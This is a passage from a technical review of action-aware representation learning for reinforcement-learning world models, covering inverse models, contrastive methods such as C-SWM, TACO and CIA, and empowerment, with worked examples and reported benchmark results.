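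The argument rules out total collapse but not partial collapse. Performance also depends heavily on the weight λ, which Ivashkov and colleagues set to 0.1, 1, 5 and 30 for their four tasks. A weight of 0.1 worked best for moving a point between two rooms, but it made planning nearly random with a simulated two-joint arm.

The theorems about multi-step inverse models do not apply here, as Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge, because the states are continuous, the inverse model spans only one step and there is no bottleneck. The forward model probably compensates in part. In the arm example, it could not predict where "up" leads if the three middle positions were merged, so the forward loss would favour separating them. But Levine and colleagues give counterexamples in which the encoder is wrong even with a forward model, if the inverse model spans too few steps.

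To test planning, Ivashkov and colleagues gave the agent an image of the goal. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, used the forward model to predict where each would lead, and scored them by the squared distance between the final prediction and the goal's representation. It then sampled new sequences similar to the best 30 and repeated this 30 times. Each goal was 25 steps away, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

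The main comparison was with SIGReg, which prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a bell-curve distribution. The two methods did about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, even though the sensorimotor model recorded the block's orientation less accurately. On the fourth task, in which a robot gripper moves a cube in three dimensions, the sensorimotor model succeeded 84% of the time and SIGReg 59%. Without either regularisation, planning was much worse on every task.

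The gap on the cube task may overstate the advantage of inverse models. Ivashkov and colleagues chose λ separately for each task but kept SIGReg's weight at 0.09 throughout. They also gave both forward models a single frame, whereas the system they took SIGReg from uses three on the cube task. But when they moved the goals further away, the sensorimotor model's success rate on the cube task stayed nearly constant and above SIGReg's, while both methods got worse with the T-shaped block.

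### Dependence on the policy that collects the data

The screen cancels out of Bayes' rule only if the policy ignores it. Suppose the robot is in the narrow corridor where "forward" and "back" both run into a wall. If the robot has not moved, the inverse model cannot distinguish the two actions, and its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Now suppose the policy prefers "forward" four to one when the screen is red and "back" four to one when it is green. Encoding the colour can reduce the loss to 0.50 nats, so training encourages the encoder to represent a screen that the robot cannot control.

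Multi-step models are more prone to this problem. A later observation often leaves the first action uncertain, so the screen is a useful clue even on open floor.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested AC-State with such data in a two-dimensional maze, adding one random number n to each observation. The policy that collected the data chose its actions by the rule

a = w₁ · g(x, y) + w₂ · tanh(n) · u

where g(x, y) points from the agent's position to a fixed goal, u is a fixed direction, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the policy depends on each. The researchers then compared how much the learned representation varied with n and with the agent's position. When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, the representation largely ignored n. At 60% and 20%, it encoded n increasingly strongly.

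This does not contradict the AC-State theorem, which requires a policy that ignores the noise. The test is also severe, because the position and n together determine the action exactly, so an encoder that keeps both can predict the action without the later observation. The theorem also requires the policy to try every action in every position, and this policy does not, because it always heads for the same goal. But the assumption that the policy ignores the noise is clearly important in practice, and it is hard to satisfy when nobody knows in advance which parts of the image are noise.

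A random policy is automatically independent of the noise, but it explores poorly. In the maze with actions that send the agent back to the start, it reached no more than a quarter of the positions. As a compromise, the planning version of AC-State has the agent take one random action and then follow a route planned with the learned codes. The inverse model predicts only the random action. If the codes ignore the screen, the route does too, but Lamb and colleagues note that an imperfect encoder can make the policy depend on the noise again. Bastankhah and colleagues add that this version relies on a finite list of states, 120 in the published code, and does not readily extend to continuous environments. They favour empowerment, an objective that also determines how the agent collects its data.

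Someone who trains on existing recordings cannot choose the policy that produced them. Ivashkov and colleagues' planning data came from scripts, expert demonstrations and an agent that had already learned its task. They accept that a biased policy could lead their encoder to capture things that the agent does not control but that correlate with its actions. Their dot experiments do not test this, because the actions were random and independent of the distractor.

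## Contrastive learning conditioned on actions

A contrastive loss needs only a score for each candidate, and the candidates can be future frames, transitions or actions. This allows three designs:

- Given the current frame and the action, the model picks the frame that followed from frames recorded at other moments.
- The model separates real transitions from false ones that contain a state from another moment.
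- Given the frames before and after, the model picks the action that the agent took from a set of alternatives.

In all three, what the encoder learns depends heavily on where the false candidates come from.

### InfoNCE and its bound

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE, the contrastive loss described earlier. For a context x, a true match y₀ and K − 1 false candidates drawn at random from the data, the loss is

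L = −E[ log ( exp S(x, y₀) / Σⱼ exp S(x, yⱼ) ) ]

where S is a learned score and the sum runs over all K candidates. The best score is the logarithm of r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y), plus any term that depends only on x. With this score, the loss is the average of log(1 + Σ r(x, yⱼ) / r(x, y₀)), where the sum now covers only the false candidates. Their ratios average 1, so for large K the loss is close to log K minus the average of log r(x, y₀). That average is the mutual information. The lower bound mentioned earlier holds for any score and any K:

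I(X; Y) ≥ log K − L

Suppose the robot is on open floor and picks its four actions equally often, so the mutual information between its action and its move is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Given the action, the model must pick the true move from K = 4 candidates. The other three come from random moments, and each has a one-in-four chance of being the same move. If N candidates fit the action, the model can only guess among them, for a loss of log N. The loss averages 0.47 nats, and the bound is log K minus this average, or 1.39 − 0.47 = 0.92. With 33 candidates, log K is 3.50 and the average loss is 2.16, so the bound rises to 1.34, close to the true 1.39.

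The bound cannot exceed log K, because the loss is never negative. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows that when the true mutual information is high and the batch is small, the estimate varies little but is far too low. According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), this is likely with inputs such as natural images.

Contrastive learning can produce good representations even when it estimates mutual information poorly. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) modified InfoNCE to estimate mutual information accurately, but this did not improve the learned representations on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning works because it learns ratios of probabilities, not because it measures information well.

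### Why a film can crowd out the robot

Without actions, the model has to pick the next frame using only the current one. Suppose the screen loops through a film of 100 different pictures, one per step, while the robot moves at random through a room of 25 cells. Guessing at random among 33 candidates gives a loss of 3.50 nats.

An encoder that represents only the film can predict the next picture exactly. A false candidate shows that picture with probability 1/100, so the average loss is 0.21. An encoder that represents only the robot's position can narrow the next position down to four cells. Ignoring the walls, a false candidate shows the robot in one of those cells with probability 4/25, and the average loss is 1.75. If the encoder has room for only one, training will favour the film. If it has room for both, representing the robot's position as well as the film can reduce the loss by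 at most 0.21.

Giving the model the action makes the robot's position more useful for prediction. The position and the action together determine the next position, so the loss for an encoder that represents only the robot falls from 1.75 to 0.70. An encoder that represents only the film still has a lower loss, 0.21. Conditioning on actions therefore strengthens the incentive to represent the robot but doesn't remove the incentive to represent a predictable screen.

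A screen that flickers at random doesn't help either version, because the current picture doesn't help predict the next one. The screen can help a method such as CURL, which matches altered copies of the same image and contrasts them with other images, because both copies show the same picture on the screen. Rudolph and colleagues warn that contrastive pretraining without action information can capture distractors that are useless for control.

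### Adding actions to predictive coding

*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar et al., 2018) added actions to contrastive predictive coding (CPC). One network summarises everything the agent has seen and done so far. A second network takes this summary and up to 30 of the agent's next actions, and a classifier then distinguishes the frame that followed those actions from one random frame. The method uses a binary contrastive loss instead of InfoNCE.

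They trained the networks on random behaviour in four three-dimensional worlds, seen from the agent's viewpoint. The table shows the loss of a probe that predicts the agent's position and orientation from the summary, so lower is better. The frame-prediction baseline reconstructs the next image from the summary and the action. Both contrastive versions use a horizon of up to 30 steps.

| World | Frame prediction | CPC without actions | CPC with actions |
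|---|---|---|---|
| Room with fixed objects | 0.118 | 0.562 | 0.240 |
| Room with randomly placed objects | 0.517 | 0.482 | 0.689 |
| Maze | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.182 |
| Hilly terrain | 1.831 | 2.280 | 1.589 |

Conditioning on actions helped in three of the four worlds, although there were only two seeds and the results without actions varied widely. Using a longer horizon mattered more. On the terrain, the action-conditioned version had a loss of 3.348 with a horizon of only one step. The view changes little in one step, so even crude features can distinguish the true next frame from a random one.

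The exception is the room with randomly placed objects, which is almost symmetric. Only faint pulses of light moving along the walls show which way the agent is facing, and the version without actions used them slightly better. Guo and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that conditioning on actions does not help with the symmetry and that the action-conditioned version may encode mainly what the actions affect. This explanation fits the film example, but the difference is small enough that it could be noise.

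Another test shows that an object's effect on the agent can determine whether the encoder retains information about it. Guo and colleagues placed two objects in a small room. In one version the objects did nothing. In the other, touching one sent the agent back to its starting point, which made the objects control-relevant in the sense used for the robot's room. For CPC with actions, the probe's loss on the objects' positions was 0.164 in the first version and 0.086 in the second. When the objects did nothing, the summary stopped encoding their positions as soon as the agent looked away.

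### Contrasting transitions

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, introduced C-SWM, which gives each object its own part of the representation. A forward model T predicts how each part will change, taking interactions between objects into account. The loss for one transition is

L = d(z + T(z, a), z′) + max(0, γ − d(z̃, z′))

where d is squared distance, z and z′ are the representations before and after the action, and z̃ represents a random state from the data. The first term makes the prediction match what happened. The second pushes random states away until they are at least γ = 1 from z′, which prevents collapse. The second term does not contain the action.

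In the main test, an agent could move each of five objects around a 5 × 5 grid. The model predicted the representation ten steps ahead, and a prediction counted as correct if the true outcome was the closest match among many reference states. C-SWM scored 99.9%, compared with 6.5% for a model built on an autoencoder and 1.4% for C-SWM trained to reconstruct pixels instead. On two Atari games, C-SWM scored only about 12%.

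Each object's two learned numbers matched its true coordinates only up to a random linear transformation, as one would expect, since forward models can fit rotated factors equally well. When one of the five objects moved at random, the score fell to 90.4%. Kipf and colleagues state that their formulation is limited to deterministic worlds.

In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) found that C-SWM failed after a seemingly trivial change, which was to fix two of the five objects in place throughout each episode. The ten-step score fell from 100% to 12% because the encoder represented only the two objects that the agent could not move.

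This follows from the loss. The fixed objects never change during an episode, so they are easy to predict. The random states almost always come from other episodes, and because two objects can occupy the grid in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, their positions nearly always distinguish one episode from another. An encoder that ignores everything the agent does can therefore bring both terms of the loss close to zero.

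Biza and colleagues fixed the problem by drawing half of the random states from the same episode. Fixed objects are the same in all of those states, so the encoder has to represent the movable ones to tell the states apart. The score recovered to 95%, and to 74% in a three-dimensional version of the grid. However, if all the random states came from the same episode, training would not require the encoder to represent things that stay constant during an episode, such as the location of the door in DoorKey, even though the agent needs to know them.

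### TACO and sequences of actions

In continuous control, an action may be a list of motor commands rather than one of four directions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, therefore learn an encoder for actions along with the one for images. With K now standing for the number of steps, TACO uses InfoNCE to maximise

I( zₜ₊ₖ ; [zₜ, uₜ, …, uₜ₊ₖ₋₁] )

where z is the representation of an image and u that of an action. The false candidates are the later frames of other examples in the batch.

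Including every action matters because, if the model is given only the current frame or only the first of several actions, the correct prediction depends on the agent's policy. Zheng and colleagues argue that the encoder's target then shifts whenever the policy improves, which can make training unstable.

After a million training steps on nine simulated-robot tasks, an existing agent, DrQ-v2, with TACO added earned 40% more reward on average than earlier agents without a world model. A second comparison isolated the effect of the contrastive loss by training the same agent with ATC, which ignores actions, or DRIML, which uses only the first action. On a task where a one-legged robot hops, TACO scored 261, DRIML 216 and ATC 112. The scores were closer on a reaching task, where TACO scored 883, DRIML 835 and ATC 863. TACO scored highest on all five tasks in this comparison, but some of the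 differences are within the variation between seeds.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues gave a simulated cheetah 20 extra action dimensions that had no effect. The action encoder learned to ignore them and grouped actions by the six dimensions that moved the cheetah. The test did not address irrelevant parts of the image.

### Picking out the action

Like other inverse models, one that contrasts actions instead of frames does not directly reward the encoder for representing a film.

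*CLOUD* (Wang, Lu and Zhao, 2020) trained a forward model and an inverse model together with contrastive learning. The inverse model's output had to be closer to the true action than to the other actions in the batch. In a simulation where noise disturbed a rope after every action, the agent arranged the rope into complex shapes 43.2% of the time, compared with 18.5% for similar models trained by regression. But the contrastive forward model alone reached 41.6%, so the inverse model was not the main reason for the improvement. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) introduced AC-MTM, which also picks the true action from those in the batch.

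Alternative actions drawn from the batch can make the task too easy. For example, the recorded robot may always have turned right at the north wall, while most of the alternatives come from elsewhere in the room and include many left turns. The model can then pick "right" by recognising the wall, without using the frame that shows what the action did.

Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, instead sample alternative actions that the agent might have taken in the same situation. Their method, Contrastive Identification of Actions (CIA), learns a proposal distribution q(a | h), which estimates how likely each action is given the history h of the last three representations and the two actions between them. The proposal is a mixture of five bell curves, clipped to the range of allowed actions. Training maximizes the probability of the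 recorded actions under this mixture without changing the encoder.

For each transition, CIA takes the action a₀ that the agent executed and draws K − 1 alternatives from the proposal. A network S scores every candidate against the next representation z′ that actually followed, and the loss is

L = E[ −log ( exp S(h, z′, a₀) / Σⱼ exp S(h, z′, aⱼ) ) ]

No one needs to know what the alternatives would have done. If π(a | h) is the policy that produced the data, the best score is

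log p(z′ | h, a) + log [ π(a | h) / q(a | h) ]

plus a term that is the same for every candidate. When the proposal matches the policy exactly, the middle term is zero, and the score ranks the actions by how well each explains what happened next.

The main proposition covers this exact match. Any score that ignores z′ then has a loss of at least log K, the loss from guessing, and every score satisfies

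I(A; Z′ | H) ≥ log K − L

The executed action and the alternatives are independent draws from the same distribution, so the history contains no information about which one the agent executed. Doing better than chance requires information from the next frame.

This also addresses the corridor example, in which the policy chooses "forward" four times as often as "back" when the screen is red. If the history records the colour, the proposal will produce the two actions in the same ratio, so the colour will not help distinguish the actual action from the proposed ones. However, the proposal receives only what the encoder represents. The encoder may still lower its loss by representing the colour early in training, before the proposal adjusts, and the CIA loss does not penalise keeping it afterwards.

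### What squared error misses

The sensorimotor world model of Ivashkov and colleagues predicts the action by regression, using squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible actions. Lee and colleagues show that seeing the next representation reduces the lowest possible error by exactly

E‖ E[A | H, Z′] − E[A | H] ‖²

which is how far it shifts that average. Information that changes the probabilities of the actions without moving their average earns nothing.

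They illustrate this with an action that has two parts, D and B. D is −1 or 1, B is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The agent starts at 0 and ends at D × |B|, so D sets the direction, the size of B sets the distance, and the sign of B has no effect. One encoder represents only the direction the agent went, and another represents both direction and distance.

Suppose the agent ends at −2. Both encoders show that D was −1. With the first, B is equally likely to be any of its four values, so its average is 0 and the squared error is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 5/2. The second shows that B was −2 or 2, but the average is still 0, so the squared error is 4. When the agent moves only one step, the squared error is 1. The two distances are equally common, so the error again averages 5/2. Regression therefore does not favor an encoder that represents distance.

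CIA does reward representing distance as well as direction. With 33 candidates, 32 are random draws from the eight actions. If the encoder represents only direction, half of these draws fit what happened, and the lowest possible loss is 2.82 nats. If it also represents distance, only a quarter fit, and the lowest possible loss falls to 2.16 nats, the same as for the robot with four actions, where a quarter of the false candidates also fit. Networks trained on the two fixed encodings reached losses very close to these values, and their squared error was 2.50 in both cases.

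Distance matters for planning. If the goal is equally likely to be at −2, −1, 1 or 2, an agent that represents only direction can reach it at most half the time, because it cannot tell a near goal from a far one.

The weakness comes from squared error, not from inverse models in general. If a model predicts the probability of each of the eight actions, representing distance also lowers its best loss, from log 4 to log 2. The weakness therefore doesn't affect AC-State and the other multi-step methods that train on the probability of the action. When Lee and colleagues trained the encoder on images of this world instead of keeping it fixed, all the methods represented distance well and planned perfectly, even one that had a forward model but no inverse loss.

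### Planning with CIA

In the full system, CIA is an additional loss for LeWM, a world model that combines a forward model with SIGReg, which pushes representations towards a bell-curve distribution. Lee and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving a two-joint arm (Reacher), moving a cube with a gripper (Cube), turning a hinged spinner with a finger (Finger), and moving a cup with a ball attached (Ball-in-Cup). Each goal was an image from 24 steps later in a recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

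They used two planners that sample many action sequences and refine them. CEM keeps the best sequences and samples new ones around them, while MPPI averages the sequences, giving better ones more weight. The table shows the percentage of goals reached, averaged over both planners and five seeds. All the methods use the same base model. "Regression" is the inverse loss of Ivashkov and colleagues.

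| Task | LeWM | Regression | AC-MTM | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 77.1 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Reacher | 69.2 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| Cube | 62.7 | 68.7 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Finger | 21.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 29.9 |
| Ball-in-Cup | 27.1 | 22.3 | 23.9 | 39.3 |
| Overall | 51.5 | 53.9 | 55.3 | 60.8 |

CIA's advantage over AC-MTM comes mostly from Finger and Ball-in-Cup. On both tasks, CIA improved on LeWM mostly with CEM. For example, CIA reached 58.0% of Ball-in-Cup goals with CEM and LeWM reached 38.1%, but with MPPI they reached 20.7% and 16.1%. The comparison also slightly favours CIA, because Lee and colleagues tuned its weight on PushT and Cube but used published weights for the other methods on those two tasks.

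CIA also takes a longer history as input than the regression model, but this probably explains little of the gap between them. Giving the regression model the same history raised its overall score only from 53.9% to 54.6%.

The representations of PushT suggest another explanation. A linear probe recovered the block's angle with an R² of 0.92 from CIA's representation, 0.91 from LeWM's, 0.77 from AC-MTM's and 0.66 from the regression model's. All three inverse methods located the pusher, which the agent moves directly, better than LeWM did, but only CIA did so without losing accuracy about the block.

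It is less clear whether CIA works by preserving more information about actions, as the theory suggests. Lee and colleagues froze the encoders and measured how much the next representation improved predictions of the action's probability. The improvement was larger than CIA's for the regression encoder on PushT, for both the regression and AC-MTM encoders on Cube, and for the LeWM encoder on Ball-in-Cup. They conclude that an encoder that predicts actions better does not reliably support planning better.

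One reason may be that the planner compares the predicted outcome with the goal by squared distance and does not use CIA's scores. A feature can be present in the representation without affecting that distance much. In a check on Cube, the gripper's opening accounted for only 1.15% of the squared gradient of CIA's planning cost, compared with 7.16% for control-geometry straightening (CGS), a method that shapes distances directly. Combining CIA with CGS raised the average score on Cube to 78.9%, but left the overall score almost unchanged at 61.0%.

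### Which alternatives, and how many

Lee and colleagues also retrained CIA with alternative actions from two simpler sources: all possible actions, sampled uniformly, and all recorded actions, regardless of the situation. To test whether the score used the next frame, they replaced z′ with one from an unrelated transition. Chance accuracy is 3%.

| Task and source of alternatives | Accuracy with true z′ | Accuracy with wrong z′ | Goals reached |
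|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, uniform | 100.0% | 86.9% | 23.3% |
| Ball-in-Cup, all recorded actions | 93.9% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| Ball-in-Cup, proposal | 90.3% | 2.8% | 39.3% |
| Cube, uniform | 100.0% | 98.3% | 60.9% |
| Cube, all recorded actions | 98.7% | 5.9% | 67.2% |
| Cube, proposal | 88.9% | 3.9% | 73.6% |

The agent planned worse when the action was easier to identify. On Finger the proposal again did best, but its lead over the recorded actions was small and uncertain. Uniform alternatives made planning slightly worse than no CIA loss on both tasks. They look nothing like real behaviour, so the model can reject them without using what happened next. The immovable objects in C-SWM caused the same kind of failure, because they also let the model reject false candidates without representing what the agent controls.

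The learned proposal is still far from the exact match that the proposition assumes. A new classifier that saw the history and the 33 candidates, but not the next frame, identified the executed action 41.5% of the time on Ball-in-Cup and 35.8% on Cube. Lee and colleagues could use a proposal that matched the data by construction only on Reacher, where the recorded actions were uniformly random.

The number of candidates has a less consistent effect. TACO's performance on a running task depended strongly on batch size, and Zheng and colleagues used 1,024 examples, four times as many as the agent TACO builds on. For CIA, increasing the candidates from 9 to 33 raised success on Finger from 24.9% to 29.9%, but using 129 brought no consistent gain on any task. Guo and colleagues used a single false frame and found that the number and source of false frames mattered much less with a longer prediction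 horizon. A larger set of random candidates is more likely to include a few that are hard to reject, which may be why the number matters less when the candidates are already plausible or the prediction is already difficult.

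## Empowerment and the representations it produces

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. Inverse models and contrastive losses use actions that some policy has already chosen, whereas maximising empowerment also determines which behaviours the agent tries.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in *Empowerment* (2005), borrowing from the theory of communication. A channel turns a transmitted signal into a received one. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing signals can achieve. Here, the signal is the agent's next n actions, and the received signal is its observation n steps later:

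Emp(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ | s)

Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on the world, the actions and the sensors, but not on how the agent currently behaves.

If the outcome of every action is certain, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the observation. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the observation, which is largest when all reachable observations are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use this to prove that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of reachable observations.

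In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent on an open grid that observes its own position. The agent can move left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and in n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. In a corner, walls block two of the four moves.

| Starting point | Steps | Reachable cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 |
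| Open floor | 2 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 |

Adding a duplicate action does not increase empowerment. If the robot has two buttons for "right", it has six actions but can still reach only five cells, so its one-step empowerment stays at 2.32 bits. Pressing all six buttons equally often would give only 2.25 bits, because the robot would go right too often. The maximum is reached by splitting a one-fifth probability between the two "right" buttons.

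A box that the agent can push increases empowerment, but only if the agent can see it. In five steps on open floor, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Near a pushable box, this rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If the sensor doesn't show the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A flickering screen never increases empowerment, because it adds possible observations without letting the agent choose between them.

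### Learning skills with a discriminator

Counting soon becomes impractical. Five actions over ten steps allow 9.8 million sequences, and the standard algorithm for noisy worlds has to enumerate them.

Empowerment calculated from fixed action sequences also underestimates what an agent can do when moves sometimes fail. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid whose cells alternate like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on half the cells, and only up and down on the other half. Any other action sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves fail at random, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. An agent that watches where it is can cross safely, but empowerment calculated from fixed sequences is very low on this grid and falls as the sequences get longer.

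Gregor and colleagues replace action sequences with skills. A skill is a policy π(a | s, z), where z is its label, and it can react to what happens. The mutual information between the skill and the final state s⁺ depends on the true probability of each skill given s⁺, which is unknown. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had already handled the same problem for action sequences by training a network q to estimate this probability. For skills, their bound becomes

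I(Z; S⁺ | s₀) ≥ E[ log q(z | s₀, s⁺) − log p(z | s₀) ]

The two sides are equal when q is exactly right. The network q is called the discriminator, and training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a skill z with probability p(z | s₀).
2. Follow its policy to a final state s⁺.
3. Reward the policy with log q(z | s₀, s⁺) − log p(z | s₀).
4. Train the discriminator to give z a higher probability for that start and end.

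Suppose a robot has three equally likely skills. Skill 1 always ends at the gate, while skills 2 and 3 both end at the box. When the robot ends at the gate, a perfect discriminator assigns probability 1 to skill 1, for a reward of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. When it ends at the box, the discriminator assigns probability 1/2 to each of skills 2 and 3, for a reward of log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. The average reward is 0.92 bits. Choosing skill 1 half the time would raise the average to 1 bit. Keeping the skills equally likely but training skill 3 to end somewhere new would raise it to 1.58 bits.

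Gregor and colleagues trained 30 skills this way in a grid where a random push followed one move in five, and different skills came to take the agent to different places. With 30 skills, the measured empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, however large the grid is. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the same objective covers ordinary goal-reaching training if each skill is a goal for the agent to reach.

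### A drive to act and a way to learn features

Researchers use empowerment for two purposes. In the older use, it is a drive, and the agent moves towards states with higher empowerment. A robot with this drive leaves the corner, where its empowerment is 1.58 bits, for the open floor, where it is 2.32 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that such an agent will not seek a goal in a state with low empowerment, so this robot would do badly at a task that required waiting in the corner.

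The other use of empowerment is to learn features, with the encoder rather than the behaviour as the final product. Klyubin and colleagues anticipated this in 2005 by asking how an agent's sensors should adapt to its actions. If sensing uses resources and the agent lives in complete darkness, maximising empowerment favours losing its eyes unless it can produce a flash of light, even a useless one.

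*Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) applies the same reasoning to learned encoders. If an encoder gives two situations the same representation, the agent must use the same skills in both. Suppose the robot starts in one of two opposite corners, with equal probability, and can take one step. If the encoder distinguishes the corners, the robot can choose among three outcomes in each, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If the encoder merges them, every skill has to make the same move in both corners, and a move that works in one corner runs into a wall in the other. Empowerment is then at most 1.5 bits.

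Levy and colleagues prove that an encoder maximizes average empowerment if it retains everything needed to predict the next observation from the action. An encoder that copies the whole image also meets this condition, so the result gives a reason to keep information but none to discard it. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) instead uses empowerment to make a visual world model favour functionally relevant features over distractors. Bastankhah and colleagues provide a theory of what empowerment keeps and drops.

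### Forward and backward representations

They study the discriminator itself, and split its input into two encodings:

q(z | s₀, s⁺) = q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺))

φ is the forward representation, which encodes the starting state, and ψ is the backward representation, which encodes the final state. In most of the theory, the agent reaches the final state after a random number of steps, with larger numbers less likely. Both representations are assumed to be minimal. Two starting states have the same φ exactly when they give the same skill probabilities for every final state, and the corresponding rule holds for ψ.

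As a result, φ groups states by what the agent can do next, and ψ groups them by how the agent could have got there. Suppose the robot walks up to a door that is unlocked half the time, whatever the robot did before. Every route to the door is equally likely to end with it locked or unlocked, so knowing whether it is locked doesn't help infer which skill the robot was following. The locked-door and unlocked-door states therefore have the same ψ, but they have different φ because the robot can go through only the unlocked door.

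Conversely, two states can have the same φ but different ψ. Suppose the robot can turn into either of two alcoves, and can do exactly the same things next from each. The alcoves have the same φ, but their ψ differs because each shows which way the robot turned. Bastankhah and colleagues solved a small example exactly. When they forced the discriminator to treat two states with identical futures alike, empowerment at an earlier state fell from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero. Existing skill-learning methods nevertheless use one encoder for both roles.

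### Renamed actions

In one version of a game, button A makes the character jump and button B makes it crouch. In another version, the buttons are swapped. An inverse model predicts which button was pressed from how the character moved, so it has to represent which version is running. A discriminator predicts the skill instead. If the "jump" skill presses the correct button in each version, the discriminator doesn't need to represent the version.

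Bastankhah and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. Suppose every action in one state has a counterpart in another state with the same outcome probabilities, and vice versa. Then the skills that maximise empowerment take matching actions in the two states, and the states have the same φ.

The proof relies on the fact that maximizing empowerment never selects a blend of other skills. If the agent always jumps with one skill and always crouches with another, and uses them equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose the agent also has a third skill, used with probability w, that produces a jump half the time and a crouch half the time. The outcomes are as varied as before, but the third skill leaves one bit of uncertainty about its outcome, so the mutual information falls to 1 − w, which is highest when w = 0. A skill that jumps in one version of the game and crouches in the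 other is this kind of blend if the agent encounters both versions while following it.

The argument no longer works if each episode stays in one version. A skill could then mean "jump" in one version and "crouch" in the other without being harder to identify, because the discriminator receives the starting state, so φ might have to record the version.

The experiment on renamed actions was of this second type. At the start of each episode, the researchers placed the agent in one of two copies of a maze and included the copy's number in the state. In the second copy, every action had twice the effect but half the range. The representations of matching positions quickly became similar during training, as the theorem predicts. However, this was an easier test than swapping the directions would have been, because pushing right moved the agent right in both copies.

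The invariance also means that an agent receiving only φ could not determine which button makes it jump. The theory avoids this problem by giving the policy the full state.

### Why the screen drops out again

The theorem on control-irrelevant features has two parts. First, the robot's actions do not affect the screen, so the final picture does not by itself reveal which skill the robot followed. Second, for any set of skills that respond to the picture, there is a set that ignores it and whose skills are at least as easy to tell apart by their effects on the rest of the room. Some empowerment-maximising set of skills therefore ignores the screen.

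The final picture is equally probable under each of these skills, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, as it did for inverse models. AC-State needs data from a policy that ignores the noise, whereas this objective can itself produce such a policy.

But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable set of skills exists, not that training will find it. Suppose the robot stands between two one-way corridors. One set of skills is "left" and "right". Another is "left if the screen is red, right if it is green" and the reverse. Both sets give the robot one bit, because the discriminator receives the colour at the start as input. With the second set, the discriminator has to use the colour to identify the skill, so φ must represent the colour.

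Bastankhah and colleagues therefore also assume that policies are minimal, meaning that among policies with the same outcomes, training selects the one whose actions depend least on the state. This probably does not exclude the corridor example, because the formal definition compares only policies that have the same outcomes from every starting state, and "left" does not have the same outcomes as "left if red, right if green" when the screen starts green. The result also requires that the noise can eventually reach any of its values from any other.

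The other assumption, that representations are minimal, may be easier to satisfy in practice. An inverse model's representation usually comes from a middle layer, which can hold information that the prediction does not use. Many skill-learning methods instead use the discriminator's output, its estimate of the skill, as the representation. This output does not depend on the screen if the best estimate of the skill does not.

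Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether the representations ignored noise because the networks were small. They separately enlarged the policy network from two layers to five, the discriminator to eight layers, and the skill space from 2 dimensions to 16. By the end of training, the representations still ignored the noise, without any explicit penalty on extra information.

### Keeping every control-relevant feature

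Dropping the screen is useful only if the representation keeps what matters for control. For the version of empowerment with a fixed number of steps, n, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that ψ distinguishes every pair of states that differ in a control-relevant feature if two conditions hold. The control-relevant part of the state must change deterministically, and for any two of its values there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach both in exactly n steps.

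At the maximum, each reachable outcome has a skill that leads to it. Because the world is deterministic, a skill that ends at one of two outcomes cannot also end at the other. The final state therefore determines which of the two skills the agent was following, so the two outcomes must have different ψ.

Bastankhah and colleagues checked this on 50 random deterministic worlds with five states each, chosen to meet the conditions. They calculated the best skills exactly and measured the distance between the skill probabilities for every pair of final states. The distance was always at least 2, which is the value for two sets of probabilities with no skill in common.

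The conditions are more restrictive than they look, because together they exclude the gate. If the gate changes deterministically, regardless of what the robot does, its state after n steps depends only on its state at the start. No starting point can lead to both an open and a shut gate in the same number of steps. The same is true of any uncontrollable feature that matters for control, including a door that stays in one place throughout an episode. The theorem therefore covers only worlds in which everything relevant to control is also controllable.

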